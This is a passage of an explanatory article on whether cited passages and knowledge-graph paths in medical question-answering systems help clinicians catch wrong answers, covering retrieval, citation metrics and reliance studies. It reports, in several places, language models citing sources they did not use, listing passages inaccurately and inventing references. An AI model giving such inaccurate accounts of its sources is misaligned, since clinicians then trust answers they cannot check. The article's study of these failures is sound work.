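# Evidence-Grounded Explanations in Medical Question Answering: Do Cited Passages and Knowledge-Graph Paths Help Clinicians Catch Wrong Answers?

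## What the explanations are and what checking an answer requires

Medical question-answering systems return a direct answer, such as a drug, a dose or a diagnosis, to a medical question asked in ordinary language. A search engine such as PubMed instead returns a list of papers for the user to read. *Biomedical Question Answering* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) surveys two decades of work on question answering and cites an estimate that a complex medical query takes an expert four hours with search engines. It also lists what clinicians ask most often: the drug of choice for a condition (11% of questions), the cause of a symptom (8%), the right test for a situation (8%) and the dose of a drug (7%).

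Most current systems rest on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Such a model can give a fluent answer that is false. Developers therefore often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds short passages from guidelines, textbooks or papers in an outside collection and adds them to the model's prompt. RAG reduces errors but does not eliminate them, so clinicians still need a way to recognize a wrong answer before acting on it. The usual remedy is to show evidence beside the answer. Jin and colleagues expect this to make answers more reliable and to allow fact checking. Showing the evidence makes checking possible, but the gain in reliability depends on someone checking the answer well.

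### Three kinds of explanation

The survey links each kind of explanation to how the system is built. Systems that retrieve documents use those documents as evidence. Other systems search a knowledge graph, which stores medical facts as triples of two concepts and the relation between them (drug, treats, disease). These systems can show a knowledge-graph path, a chain of triples that links concepts in the question to the answer. A system can also search a database of questions that experts have already answered and reuse the answer to the one closest to the new question. Its explanation is a similar-question pointer, which refers the user to the earlier question. A single system may combine these methods. For example, Jin and colleagues describe KMQA, which uses both texts and a knowledge base.

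An invented case shows how the three look to a clinician. The question is "A woman who is 38 weeks pregnant has a bladder infection. Which antibiotic should she take?" The system answers "nitrofurantoin", a common antibiotic for such infections. This is wrong because nitrofurantoin taken this close to birth can destroy the newborn's red blood cells, and drug labels rule out its use at this stage for that reason.

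| Kind of explanation | What the clinician sees beside the answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Cited passage | "Nitrofurantoin is a first-choice treatment for lower urinary tract infection in pregnancy." |
| Knowledge-graph path | bladder infection → caused by → *Escherichia coli* → inhibited by → nitrofurantoin |
| Similar-question pointer | "Which antibiotic suits a bladder infection in pregnancy?" Vetted answer: nitrofurantoin |

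Nothing in the right-hand column is false. Each item is on topic and agrees with the answer, but none mentions the week of pregnancy, on which the decision depends. Each also requires a different kind of checking. For the passage, the clinician has to compare a general recommendation with a particular patient. For the path, the clinician has to judge every link and then whether the chain amounts to a recommendation at all, since a drug that inhibits a bacterium in the laboratory may still be the wrong drug for the patient. For the pointer, the clinician has to spot how two similar-looking questions differ.

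### Justifying an answer and reporting how the system reached it

An explanation can justify an answer by giving the reader grounds to believe it, or it can show what the system used to reach the answer. An explanation is faithful if it shows this accurately. People tend to assume that a citation both justifies the answer and shows what the system used.

A citation can be correct, in that the document supports the statement, even if the model did not use the document to produce the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" The model can write "Berlin" from memory, then find a retrieved document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cite it. They call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved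 the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations failed to meet that standard.

Readers could not have identified those citations, because the output is the same whether or not the model used the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that a test of faithfulness has to look inside the model. It uses activation patching, a method unavailable to a clinician on a ward, in which researchers alter internal signals one component at a time and check whether the citation changes.

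Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model actually used, matters. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that for a single decision it matters less than whether the explanation lets a person verify the answer. An after-the-fact justification is good enough if it permits a check, while a perfectly faithful printout of a large model's numerical weights permits none. Wallat and colleagues reply in effect that medical documents are complex, that a simple check of the text may miss errors, and that unfaithful citations foster misplaced trust. Both positions can be right about different readers. If the model never used a cited passage, a clinician who reads it and finds that it settles the matter for this patient still loses nothing. But a clinician who takes the citation as a sign that the system consulted the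 guideline, and therefore trusts parts of the answer she cannot check, has been misled. To catch a particular wrong answer, a reader has to rely on the justification the explanation offers.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes a way of training medical models to ground their claims in evidence, counts a claim as "citation-faithful" when at least one cited item entails it. This property is citation support, which means that the cited text establishes the claim rather than merely covering the same topic. The word "faithful" can be misleading here, because citation support doesn't show how the model arrived at the claim.

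### What has to go right

For an explanation to expose a wrong answer, six conditions must all hold:

1. The source exists, and the reader can reach it.
2. The source is sound and applies to the patient in question.
3. The mismatch between source and claim is visible in what the reader gets to see.
4. The reader opens the source.
5. The reader judges correctly whether it establishes the claim.
6. The reader acts on that judgement and rejects the answer.

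Suppose the guideline in the nitrofurantoin case is real and current, but its warning about late pregnancy appears two paragraphs below the sentence the system displays. A clinician who reads every word of the displayed passage concludes that the answer is well supported, because the passage omits the warning. If the passage included it, catching the error would depend on whether she opened the passage, recognized that the warning applies at 38 weeks, and was willing to overrule the system. She might also know the warning already and catch the error without help from the explanation.

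An explanation exposes a wrong answer only if all six conditions hold, so modest weaknesses compound. If, for illustration, each condition held 90% of the time given that the earlier ones held, an explanation would expose a wrong answer only 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). A system can therefore perform respectably on every component test and still let many errors through.

A failed check does not establish whether the answer is wrong. Wallat and colleagues note that references to nonexistent documents are relatively easy to spot, but a reader who finds one learns only that the citation is bad. Fok and Weld describe the general case, a correct answer with a bad explanation, as being right for the wrong reason. The reader may then reject the correct answer, and even one who doesn't must work out the problem from scratch and saves no time. Fok and Weld call the opposite case, a wrong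 answer with a credible reason, "plausible but wrong", as in the nitrofurantoin example.

Fok and Weld use a maze to illustrate when explanations help. Finding out whether a maze has a way out is slow, but once a system draws the route, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this sort of check. In the five where it did, people working with the system did better than either the people or the system alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the system's recommendations and confidence scores produced the same gain without any explanation. This pattern fits their account, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the studies. Two of the five successful tasks involved answering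 trivia or encyclopaedia questions, where a sentence from a trusted source can settle the answer.

Clinical questions often lack that form. Fok and Weld vary the maze so that it has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. They conjecture that a drawn route to one exit no longer helps much, because the reader would need to see the best route to each. The most common question in Jin and colleagues' list, the drug of choice for a condition, has the same structure. A passage showing that a drug works does not establish that it is the best one for this patient, so the reader still has to compare it with the alternatives.

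### What studies measure

Experiments on explanations report several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Preference is the reader's choice between answers or displays. Accuracy with assistance is the share of final decisions that are right after the person has seen the system's answer. Detection of wrong answers is the share of the system's wrong answers that the person rejects. Overreliance is accepting the system's answer when it is wrong.

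Trust is a poor guide to whether people will catch wrong answers, because they can overrule a system they trust or follow one they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 200 people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews, with or without highlighted words to explain the system's verdict. Average trust was nearly identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), but people who saw explanations more often switched to the system's answer when it was right and they had been wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Participants reported relying on the system less if they used the underlying evidence and more if they used its explanations. Readers may therefore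 do less checking with a display that raises trust scores.

Another weakness of preference ratings is that readers can give them without deciding whether an answer is correct. If a system is right nine times in ten, most of the answers readers rate are correct, and readers can prefer a display for its length or polish even if it doesn't help them catch the wrong answer.

Accuracy with assistance is a harder measure and the most common one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions. Accuracy alone cannot show whether people told good advice from bad, because it rises whenever they defer to a system that is better than they are, whether or not they notice its mistakes. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so most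 of this literature applies to clinicians only by analogy.

### Counting who was right at first

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two fractions to separate these behaviours. The person answers alone, sees the system's answer and then answers again. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the system changed the person's mind or merely agreed.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
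| **Person right at first** | Agreement, in neither fraction | RSR: does the person keep the right answer? |
| **Person wrong at first** | RAIR: does the person adopt the system's answer? | In neither fraction |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are then:

RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the system's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the system right

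RSR = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the system wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. An invented example shows why both are needed. A doctor answers 100 questions. She and the system are both right on 60 and both wrong on 5. She alone is right on 10, and the system alone is right on 25. When she sees the system's answers without citations, she adopts 10 of the 25 corrections and keeps 8 of the 10 answers that only she had right, so she ends with 78 correct. When the answers come with citations, she adopts 20 corrections but keeps only 4 of those 10, and ends with 84 correct. Her accuracy is six percentage points higher with citations, but the number of right answers she gives up for the system's wrong ones triples, from two to six.

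Real experiments show the same opposition. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a dermatology RAG system that shows its citations, with 46 physicians. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 23 of the 736 decisions a physician switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A score that combines following good advice with overriding bad advice can rise even when people don't override bad advice more often. In the two comparisons of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The authors warn against taking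 the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice against contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. It can lead to overreliance, but people can also over-rely because they have no means of knowing better. Chanda and colleagues expect automation bias to appear as a high RAIR with an RSR near zero, but a person who deliberately defers to the system would produce the same scores. Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome because such deference can be sensible. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999%, it makes sense to accept the system's answer even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the person's decision, but not of the explanation, because someone who accepts every answer has no use for one.

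Neither RAIR nor RSR counts cases in which the clinician's first answer and the system's answer are both wrong. They can therefore leave out cases in which a clinician consults the system because she does not know the answer. CORA was wrong in 92 of the decisions that Chanda and colleagues recorded. The physician's first answer was right in 48 of these, which RSR covers. It was wrong in the other 44, and the published counts imply that none of them ended in a right answer.

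## How a system finds passages and answers from them

A system picks a handful of passages from thousands or millions and shows them beside its answer. The clinician who checks the answer usually sees no others.

### Cutting and ranking passages

Developers first choose the documents, and a program cuts them into passages short enough to search and to fit in a prompt. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, split two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed carotid arteries, at sentence boundaries into 770 passages of at most 1,024 characters. Cutting can separate a recommendation from its exception. The nitrofurantoin warning, for example, could easily end up in a different passage from the recommendation. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented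 Generation for Large Language Models*, split a German guideline on oral cancer into passages of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words), with neighbouring passages sharing 64 tokens. This overlap keeps a sentence at the boundary whole, but it doesn't keep a recommendation together with an exception several paragraphs away.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the same model (or a partner trained alongside it) turns the question into a vector too, and the system ranks the passages by the angle between each passage vector and the question vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

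cosine similarity of q and p = (q · p) ÷ (length of q × length of p)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the question about the woman at 38 weeks became (3, 4). The question vector and all three passage vectors below have length 5, so each product is divided by 25.

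| Passage (invented) | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Nitrofurantoin is a first-choice treatment for lower urinary tract infection in pregnancy." | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 |
| "Do not give nitrofurantoin close to birth." | (0, 5) | (0 + 20) ÷ 25 = 0.80 |
| "Bladder infections are common in women." | (5, 0) | (15 + 0) ÷ 25 = 0.60 |

A system that passes on only the highest-scoring passage leaves out the warning. The first two passages are both about the right drug in pregnancy, but the score has no separate term for which one answers the question.

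A system can also rank passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. BM25, the standard method of this kind, is much simpler than an embedding model and still competitive. Vach and colleagues tested five search methods on 384 questions and counted how often the right passage was among the first five results. The rate was 82.0% for BM25, 78.4% for the best embedding model and 34.1% for the worst. The difference between BM25 and the best embedding model was not statistically significant. A language model had written each question from the passage the search was meant to find, which probably helps a method that matches words. A clinician's own question may share fewer words with the guideline.

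Vollmer and colleagues used both methods and merged the two rankings. Each passage gets a score of 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each list, and the system adds the two scores. A passage ranked third on both lists (0.0317) therefore places above one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other (0.0307). A second model, the reranker, then reorders the top 20. It processes the question and passage together, so it can pick up a detail such as "close to birth" that two separately computed vectors may not capture. The reranker runs last because applying it to every passage in a large collection would take too long. The system then puts the five best passages into the prompt with the question.

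### Judging whether the evidence suffices

Ranking always produces a best match, even when the collection contains nothing useful. CORA, the dermatology system of Chanda and colleagues, therefore includes a check on the search results before it answers. It has three collections to draw on: 72 European guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook, and 7,936 case reports from 2004 to 2024, which the developers added because guidelines and textbooks cover rare conditions thinly. For each question it works as follows:

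1. A language model that directs the search plans which collections to use and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The system retrieves the 50 candidates whose vectors are closest to the query.
3. The directing model judges whether they contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it states what is missing.
4. It rewrites the query to fill that gap and searches again, for up to three rounds in all.
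5. The system pools the results and removes duplicates, and a reranker selects ten passages.
6. A second language model receives the ten numbered passages with the question. Its instructions are to answer only from them and to list the numbers of those it used.

The third step improves on plain ranking, but it makes one language model's evidence depend on another's judgement. The search also stops after three rounds, even if the evidence is insufficient. In the sixth step, the model itself generates the list of passages it used, so the list may not match what it actually used.

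### What retrieval does to accuracy

Chanda and colleagues compared five language models with and without CORA's retrieval on two sets of questions. The first set contained multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical examinations, for which CORA could search the guidelines and the textbook. The second contained open questions built from case reports that first became public in 2025 or later, after every tested model had been trained. For these questions, CORA searched the older case reports.

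| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Questions from new case reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.7% → 93.0% | 77.1% → 80.5% |
| Llama 4 | +1.4 points | 51.3% → 62.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | +1.8 points | 55.1% → 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | +3.9 points | 46.5% → 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 76.9% → 85.5% | 37.5% → 60.2% |

Weak models gained the most from retrieval, and GPT-5's gain on the multiple-choice questions was indistinguishable from zero. Every model gained more on the new cases, as expected if retrieval supplies knowledge the models lack, although the open questions were also harder and left more room to improve.

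Chanda and colleagues compared the models only on questions for which CORA's own check had found sufficient evidence. These were 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice questions (45.5%) and 437 of 998 questions from case reports (43.8%). The comparison is fair because both versions answered the same questions, but it shows only how CORA performs when its search goes well. If retrieval made no difference on the remaining multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3's gain over the full set would fall from 8.6 points to 3.9. If weak evidence led the model to more wrong answers on those questions, the gain would be smaller still. The 46 physicians in CORA's later study also answered questions that had passed the check.

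*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), the largest expert evaluation of ordinary retrieval, found that it made answers slightly worse. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the United States medical licensing examination. Each model answered every question with and without 16 retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages, the references and the 800 answers.

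With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell by 6 percentage points from 68.0%, and Llama's fell by 1 point from 39.5%. The experts also checked how many of the statements needed for a correct answer were included, and this coverage fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama. Most of these drops are small, and the experts agreed only moderately about what counted as factual, so the safer conclusion is that retrieval did not help. Both models are also much less capable than those in use in late 2026.

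Retrieval did help when the passages came from a single guideline. Vollmer and colleagues asked five models 50 questions about oral cancer, each with and without passages from the guideline. An automated judge (a sixth language model) scored accuracy from 1 to 5 without being told which answers used the passages. Retrieval raised the score by 0.64 points on average. Mistral Small gained 0.94 points, while GPT-5 gained 0.30, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The share of answers containing a fabricated or contradicted claim fell from 42% to 4%, with declines in all five models.

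Vollmer and colleagues had planned to rely on three surgeons as blinded raters. They removed the citations from the answers to hide which ones had used the guideline, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The automated judge is not given this information, though it could still favour a recognizable style. A more basic limitation is that the correct answers came from the same guideline the models could search, so a model without access to it could lose marks for reasonable advice that differed from the German text.

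That design also explains much of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues. Every question about oral cancer could be answered from one 156-page document, and the search placed the relevant text among the first five passages for 92% of questions. Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of passages from PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and guidelines, without a reranker, for questions not written to match them. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, found a similar gap in a related task, where a language model compares claims with retrieved passages to flag the false ones. The same search method and model flagged 81% of the false claims in a set written from research papers, most of which were in the collection, but only 17% of the errors that clinicians had marked in long answers about mental health and pregnancy.

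The oral-cancer test better matches a hospital that wants answers from its own guidelines, while the test by Kim and colleagues better matches one that offers a general literature search. In either setting, a strong model may gain little accuracy from retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues expect the accuracy benefit to fade as models improve, and think the lasting benefit is being able to trace a recommendation to its source. The quality of the retrieved evidence then matters more, because the passages serve mainly to let someone check the answer.

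### When nothing relevant turns up

In their expert evaluation, Kim and colleagues counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements that a correct answer needs. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages were. All the passages for a question together supported just 33% of the necessary statements. Retrieval was worse for examination questions than for patients' questions, apparently because the long case histories steered the search towards incidental details.

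These counts do not distinguish between evidence that was missing from the collection and evidence that the search failed to find. The two problems need different remedies, because a better ranking method cannot retrieve a document that is not in the collection. On the neurovascular guidelines, Vach and colleagues traced 40 of 50 wrong answers to retrieval. Sometimes the system had confused carotid artery surgery with stent placement, and sometimes splitting the document had made a table unreadable.

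Models given irrelevant passages usually cite them anyway. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per answer. Some of the resulting errors are obvious. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and described her. But an irrelevant citation is a weak sign that a statement is wrong. GPT-4o's statements were true 95.2% of the time when they cited irrelevant passages and 97.1% when they cited relevant ones, presumably because it could answer without the passages. For Llama, the figures were 85.5% and 93.8%. A clinician who rejected every GPT-4o statement with an irrelevant citation would discard about twenty true statements for each false one.

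Kim and colleagues tried two fixes. They trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages, and they had the model draft an answer first and then searched with that draft instead of the question. Together, the two changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on one examination set and GPT-4o's by up to 6.6 points on another, although GPT-4o did not improve on three easier sets. The filter still discarded about a third of the relevant passages. If the draft answer is wrong, the system searches for text that resembles it, and the clinician may then see evidence that fits the mistake. Accuracy scores don't capture this risk, and Kim and colleagues did not test for it.

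### The right disease but the wrong patient

A passage can concern the right disease and still not apply to the patient. *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026) gives the example of long-term warfarin for Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The recommendation covers children with large coronary artery aneurysms. Someone who reads only that warfarin treats Kawasaki disease would not know that the recommendation depends on the patient being a child and having large aneurysms.

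Sometimes the passage states the condition its answer depends on, but the reader has to do the conversion. Huang and colleagues describe a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen, paired with a passage that gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a 70 kg adult, the passage allows 350–700 mg, so the two agree. For a 20 kg child, it allows 100–200 mg, so 400 mg is at least double the dose, which a reader who skims may miss.

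Similarity scores are poorly suited to catching such mismatches, because a passage about the wrong group shares nearly all of its content with a passage about the right one. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* reports failures in which closely similar passages were not clinically relevant, including some that did not match the clinical stage in question. *MATRI* (2026), which describes an assistant for maternal health in India, therefore tests whether a search finds evidence that bears directly on the answer, and counts merely related passages as insufficient. It warns that a passage on the right topic can lead to unsafe advice if it omits the point at which a patient needs urgent care.

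One case from Kim and colleagues shows how hard this failure is to notice. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly treated a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL in a question as normal. With retrieval, it found a passage that gave an upper limit of 25, which did not fit the context of the question, and called the level abnormal. A clinician who opened that passage would see that 28 is above 25 and take the wrong answer as confirmed, unless she already knew that a different range applied.

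### Guidelines that are out of date

Developers often adopt retrieval so that a system can follow new guidelines without retraining, but this works only if someone keeps the collection current. Cosine similarity does not account for dates, so an old recommendation may match a question as well as its replacement does. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a confident justification in a model's answer can make an obsolete recommendation harder to detect, because the evidence behind it was valid under earlier standards. The same is true of a retrieved passage. The source is real and supports the claim, so a reader can detect the problem only by noticing the date or knowing the newer guideline.

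Standard tests can miss this failure. Vollmer and colleagues ran their comparison with and without retrieval in July 2026, but they used the March 2021 version of the oral-cancer guideline both as the collection and as the source of correct answers. Their test measured how well a system finds and repeats that guideline, so it could not detect recommendations that had changed since.

One remedy is to rank evidence by age and type as well as topic. *M-Eval* (2025) gives a systematic review 7 points and a randomized trial 6, adds up to 1 point for recency, and then has a language model adjust the score. The weights may be wrong in a given case. A brand-new trial gets 7 points, the same as an old review with no recency bonus, so the rule alone would not rank the trial above a review it had overturned.

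Putting both the old and the new document in the prompt may not solve the problem either. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) warns that conflicting guidelines can mislead even the strongest models. It focuses mainly on patients with several diseases, for whom two current guidelines may recommend incompatible treatments. In such cases, choosing the newer guideline does not resolve the conflict.

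### Good passages that the model ignores

Even when a search finds relevant passages, the model may not use them. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received and Llama cited 28%. When GPT-4o did not cite a passage that supported a necessary statement, its answer covered that statement 60.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% when it answered the same questions without any passages. Kim and colleagues suspect that the other passages distracted it.

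The model can also draw a wrong answer from the right passage. Such reasoning errors accounted for 8 of the 50 wrong answers on the neurovascular guidelines, including one in which the model misread the age limit for an operation that removes part of the skull after a stroke. To estimate how much a better search could improve accuracy, Vollmer and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek, the correct section of the guideline directly. It scored 4.96 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with ordinary retrieval and 4.08 with no retrieval. They attribute the remaining errors under ordinary retrieval partly to the search and partly to the model's use of the retrieved passages.

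It can be easier for a clinician to notice that an answer ignores a passage than that it relies on an outdated one, because the ignored passage contradicts the answer. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), which tests a maternal-health assistant that runs on a phone, describes a question about itching. The system found a passage calling for prompt assessment, but its answer softened that instruction. A clinician could see the difference by comparing the two if the passage was on the screen. CORA, for example, shows only the passages that the model lists as used, so a clinician would not see a warning that the model overlooked and did not list.

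## Whether a cited source supports the claim

A system has to connect the passages it finds to the sentences of its answer. CORA leaves this to the language model, which lists the passages it used. Other systems write the answer first and then search for sources. The method affects how well the sources support the answer and whether they influenced it.

### Three ways to attach a citation

References that a language model writes from memory are often useless. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. Llama 3 8B and UltraMedical, a model specialized in medicine, produced references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o formatted its references correctly, but all of them dated from before 2018. Wang and colleagues therefore took the citations in their main experiments from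 a collection of 24.6 million PubMed documents.

They compared three methods:

- In citing during generation, the system retrieves documents first, and the model cites them as it writes.
- In citing afterwards, the model writes its answer from memory. The system then searches PubMed for each statement, and a language model picks the citations from the results.
- In citing in both passes, the model cites retrieved documents as it writes, and the system then runs a second search for each finished statement. It merges the two sets of citations and removes duplicates.

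A search based on a finished statement or a draft answer tends to find text that agrees with it, even when it is wrong.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two scores describe how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that have full support, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute any support:

citation recall = statements that their cited sources, taken together, fully support ÷ all statements

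citation precision = citations that support their statement at least in part ÷ all citations

An invented answer to the question about the pregnant woman shows how they work. It has four sentences and four citations to three sources.

| Sentence | Cited sources | Full support? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bladder infections in pregnancy need an antibiotic." | A, which recommends antibiotics | Yes | A |
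| "Nitrofurantoin is a first-choice drug and is safe until birth." | A, which calls it a first choice; B, on how it kills bacteria | No | A but not B |
| "The usual course is seven days." | C, which gives seven days | Yes | C |
| "Symptoms should improve within two days." | None | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations help, so precision is 75%. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1:

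F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60

The sentence about safety until birth is dangerous, but source A is still credited with a point there because it supports the harmless half. Without the words "and is safe until birth", recall would rise to 75%, but the recommendation would be just as wrong. Both scores compare an answer with its sources, so neither measures whether the answer is right for the patient.

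The scores also depend on who judges support. Wang and colleagues scored citations automatically and compared several judge models with medical doctors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The doctors agreed with one another at 0.83 on whether a statement was fully supported and at 0.66 on whether a single citation helped. The best models agreed with the doctors at 0.62 and 0.54. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, but the differences between the three citation methods were mostly large.

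### Better citations with worse answers

The table gives F1 as a percentage and accuracy as the share of yes/no answers that were right. PubMedQA is a second set of questions, built from PubMed papers. Citing during generation and citing in both passes use the same answers, so they share one accuracy column.

| Questions and model | F1, during | F1, afterwards | F1, both | Accuracy, during or both | Accuracy, afterwards |
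|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 85.0 | 72.1 |
| BioASQ, UltraMedical | 28.0 | 55.4 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 68.1 |
| BioASQ, GPT-4o | 52.5 | 80.3 | 84.4 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| PubMedQA, Llama 3 8B | 36.7 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 55.8 |
| PubMedQA, UltraMedical | 30.9 | 62.2 | 53.1 | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| PubMedQA, GPT-4o | 56.3 | 79.0 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 50.6 |

Citing only during generation gave the weakest citations in all six rows of the table. Citing both during and after generation gave the best citations in five. The exception was UltraMedical on PubMedQA, which did better with citations added only afterwards. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the advantage of citing at both stages as consistent across models.

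Answer accuracy matters more to a clinician than citation quality, and choosing a system by its citations can mean choosing the less accurate one. When GPT-4o answered PubMedQA questions from memory and the system added citations afterwards, citation F1 was 79.0 but only half the answers were right. When it answered from retrieved documents and cited them as it wrote, citation F1 was only 56.3 but three-quarters of the answers were right.

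A separate experiment with Llama shows the same conflict. The system added citations after the model answered in both conditions, and the only difference was whether the model read retrieved documents first. Reading them raised accuracy from 71.4% to 82.9% but lowered citation recall from 59.1% to 49.0% and citation precision from 52.9% to 42.8%. Wang and colleagues explain that a source can support a statement that is false or irrelevant. PubMed is also so large that a search can probably find some support for many mistaken claims.

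### Five faults

*Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition, kept two properties of a citation apart: whether the source is real and whether it contains the information. The reviewers for *Prompt matters* even allowed for links that led to the wrong page but to the right information. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether the source suits the user's situation. Together, these distinctions give five faults:

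1. The source does not exist. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, found invented articles with plausible titles and made-up web addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic.
2. The source exists but is about another subject. A search by Wang and colleagues matched a claim about the toxin chlorotoxin with a document about calitoxin, a different toxin.
3. The source is on topic but does not establish the claim. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions and use less.
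4. The source contradicts the claim. In another answer from the same article, a model wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, and cited a source that had reached the opposite conclusion.
5. The source supports the claim but is itself wrong or does not apply. The passage that recommends nitrofurantoin in pregnancy has this fault when the patient is at 38 weeks.

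A reader can detect an invented source by trying to open it, and a source on another subject by looking at its title. To notice that a source contradicts a claim or fails to establish it, she has to compare the two closely, and the answer may still be debatable. For example, the sentence that Stanford HAI quotes from the gambling source is about whether each criterion has equal impact, which is not quite the same as whether the criteria apply equally to every group. Based on that sentence alone, a strict reader might say that the source fails to establish the claim rather than contradicts it. A reader may be unable to tell from a source itself that it is wrong or unsuitable for the patient.

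Citation precision gives a source that contradicts the claim a zero, the same as an irrelevant source, although only the contradiction is evidence against the answer. A source that supports a false claim gets the full score on both precision and recall.

Invented sources are the easiest fault to find, but they are a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, put 216 questions from clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to GPT-4, without a search function, in spring 2024. Librarians had already answered these questions from the literature, and 83% of GPT-4's answers contained every point the librarians considered critical. The team tried to trace 162 references from a sample of the answers and could confirm only 60 as real. Nobody checked what else GPT-4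 had included in its answers, so the 83% may overstate their accuracy.

### SourceCheckup

Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford developed SourceCheckup, an early large-scale test of whether medical chatbots cite sources that support their statements. The figures here come from the preprint that Stanford HAI described in February 2024. The team published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

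The pipeline generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for physicians from the reference service UpToDate, and posts on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. It collects a model's answer and sources, splits the answer into statements, and has GPT-4 check each statement against the sources. A statement counts as supported if at least one source anywhere in the answer backs it. In one respect this is more lenient than citation recall, which requires the source to be attached to the statement it supports.

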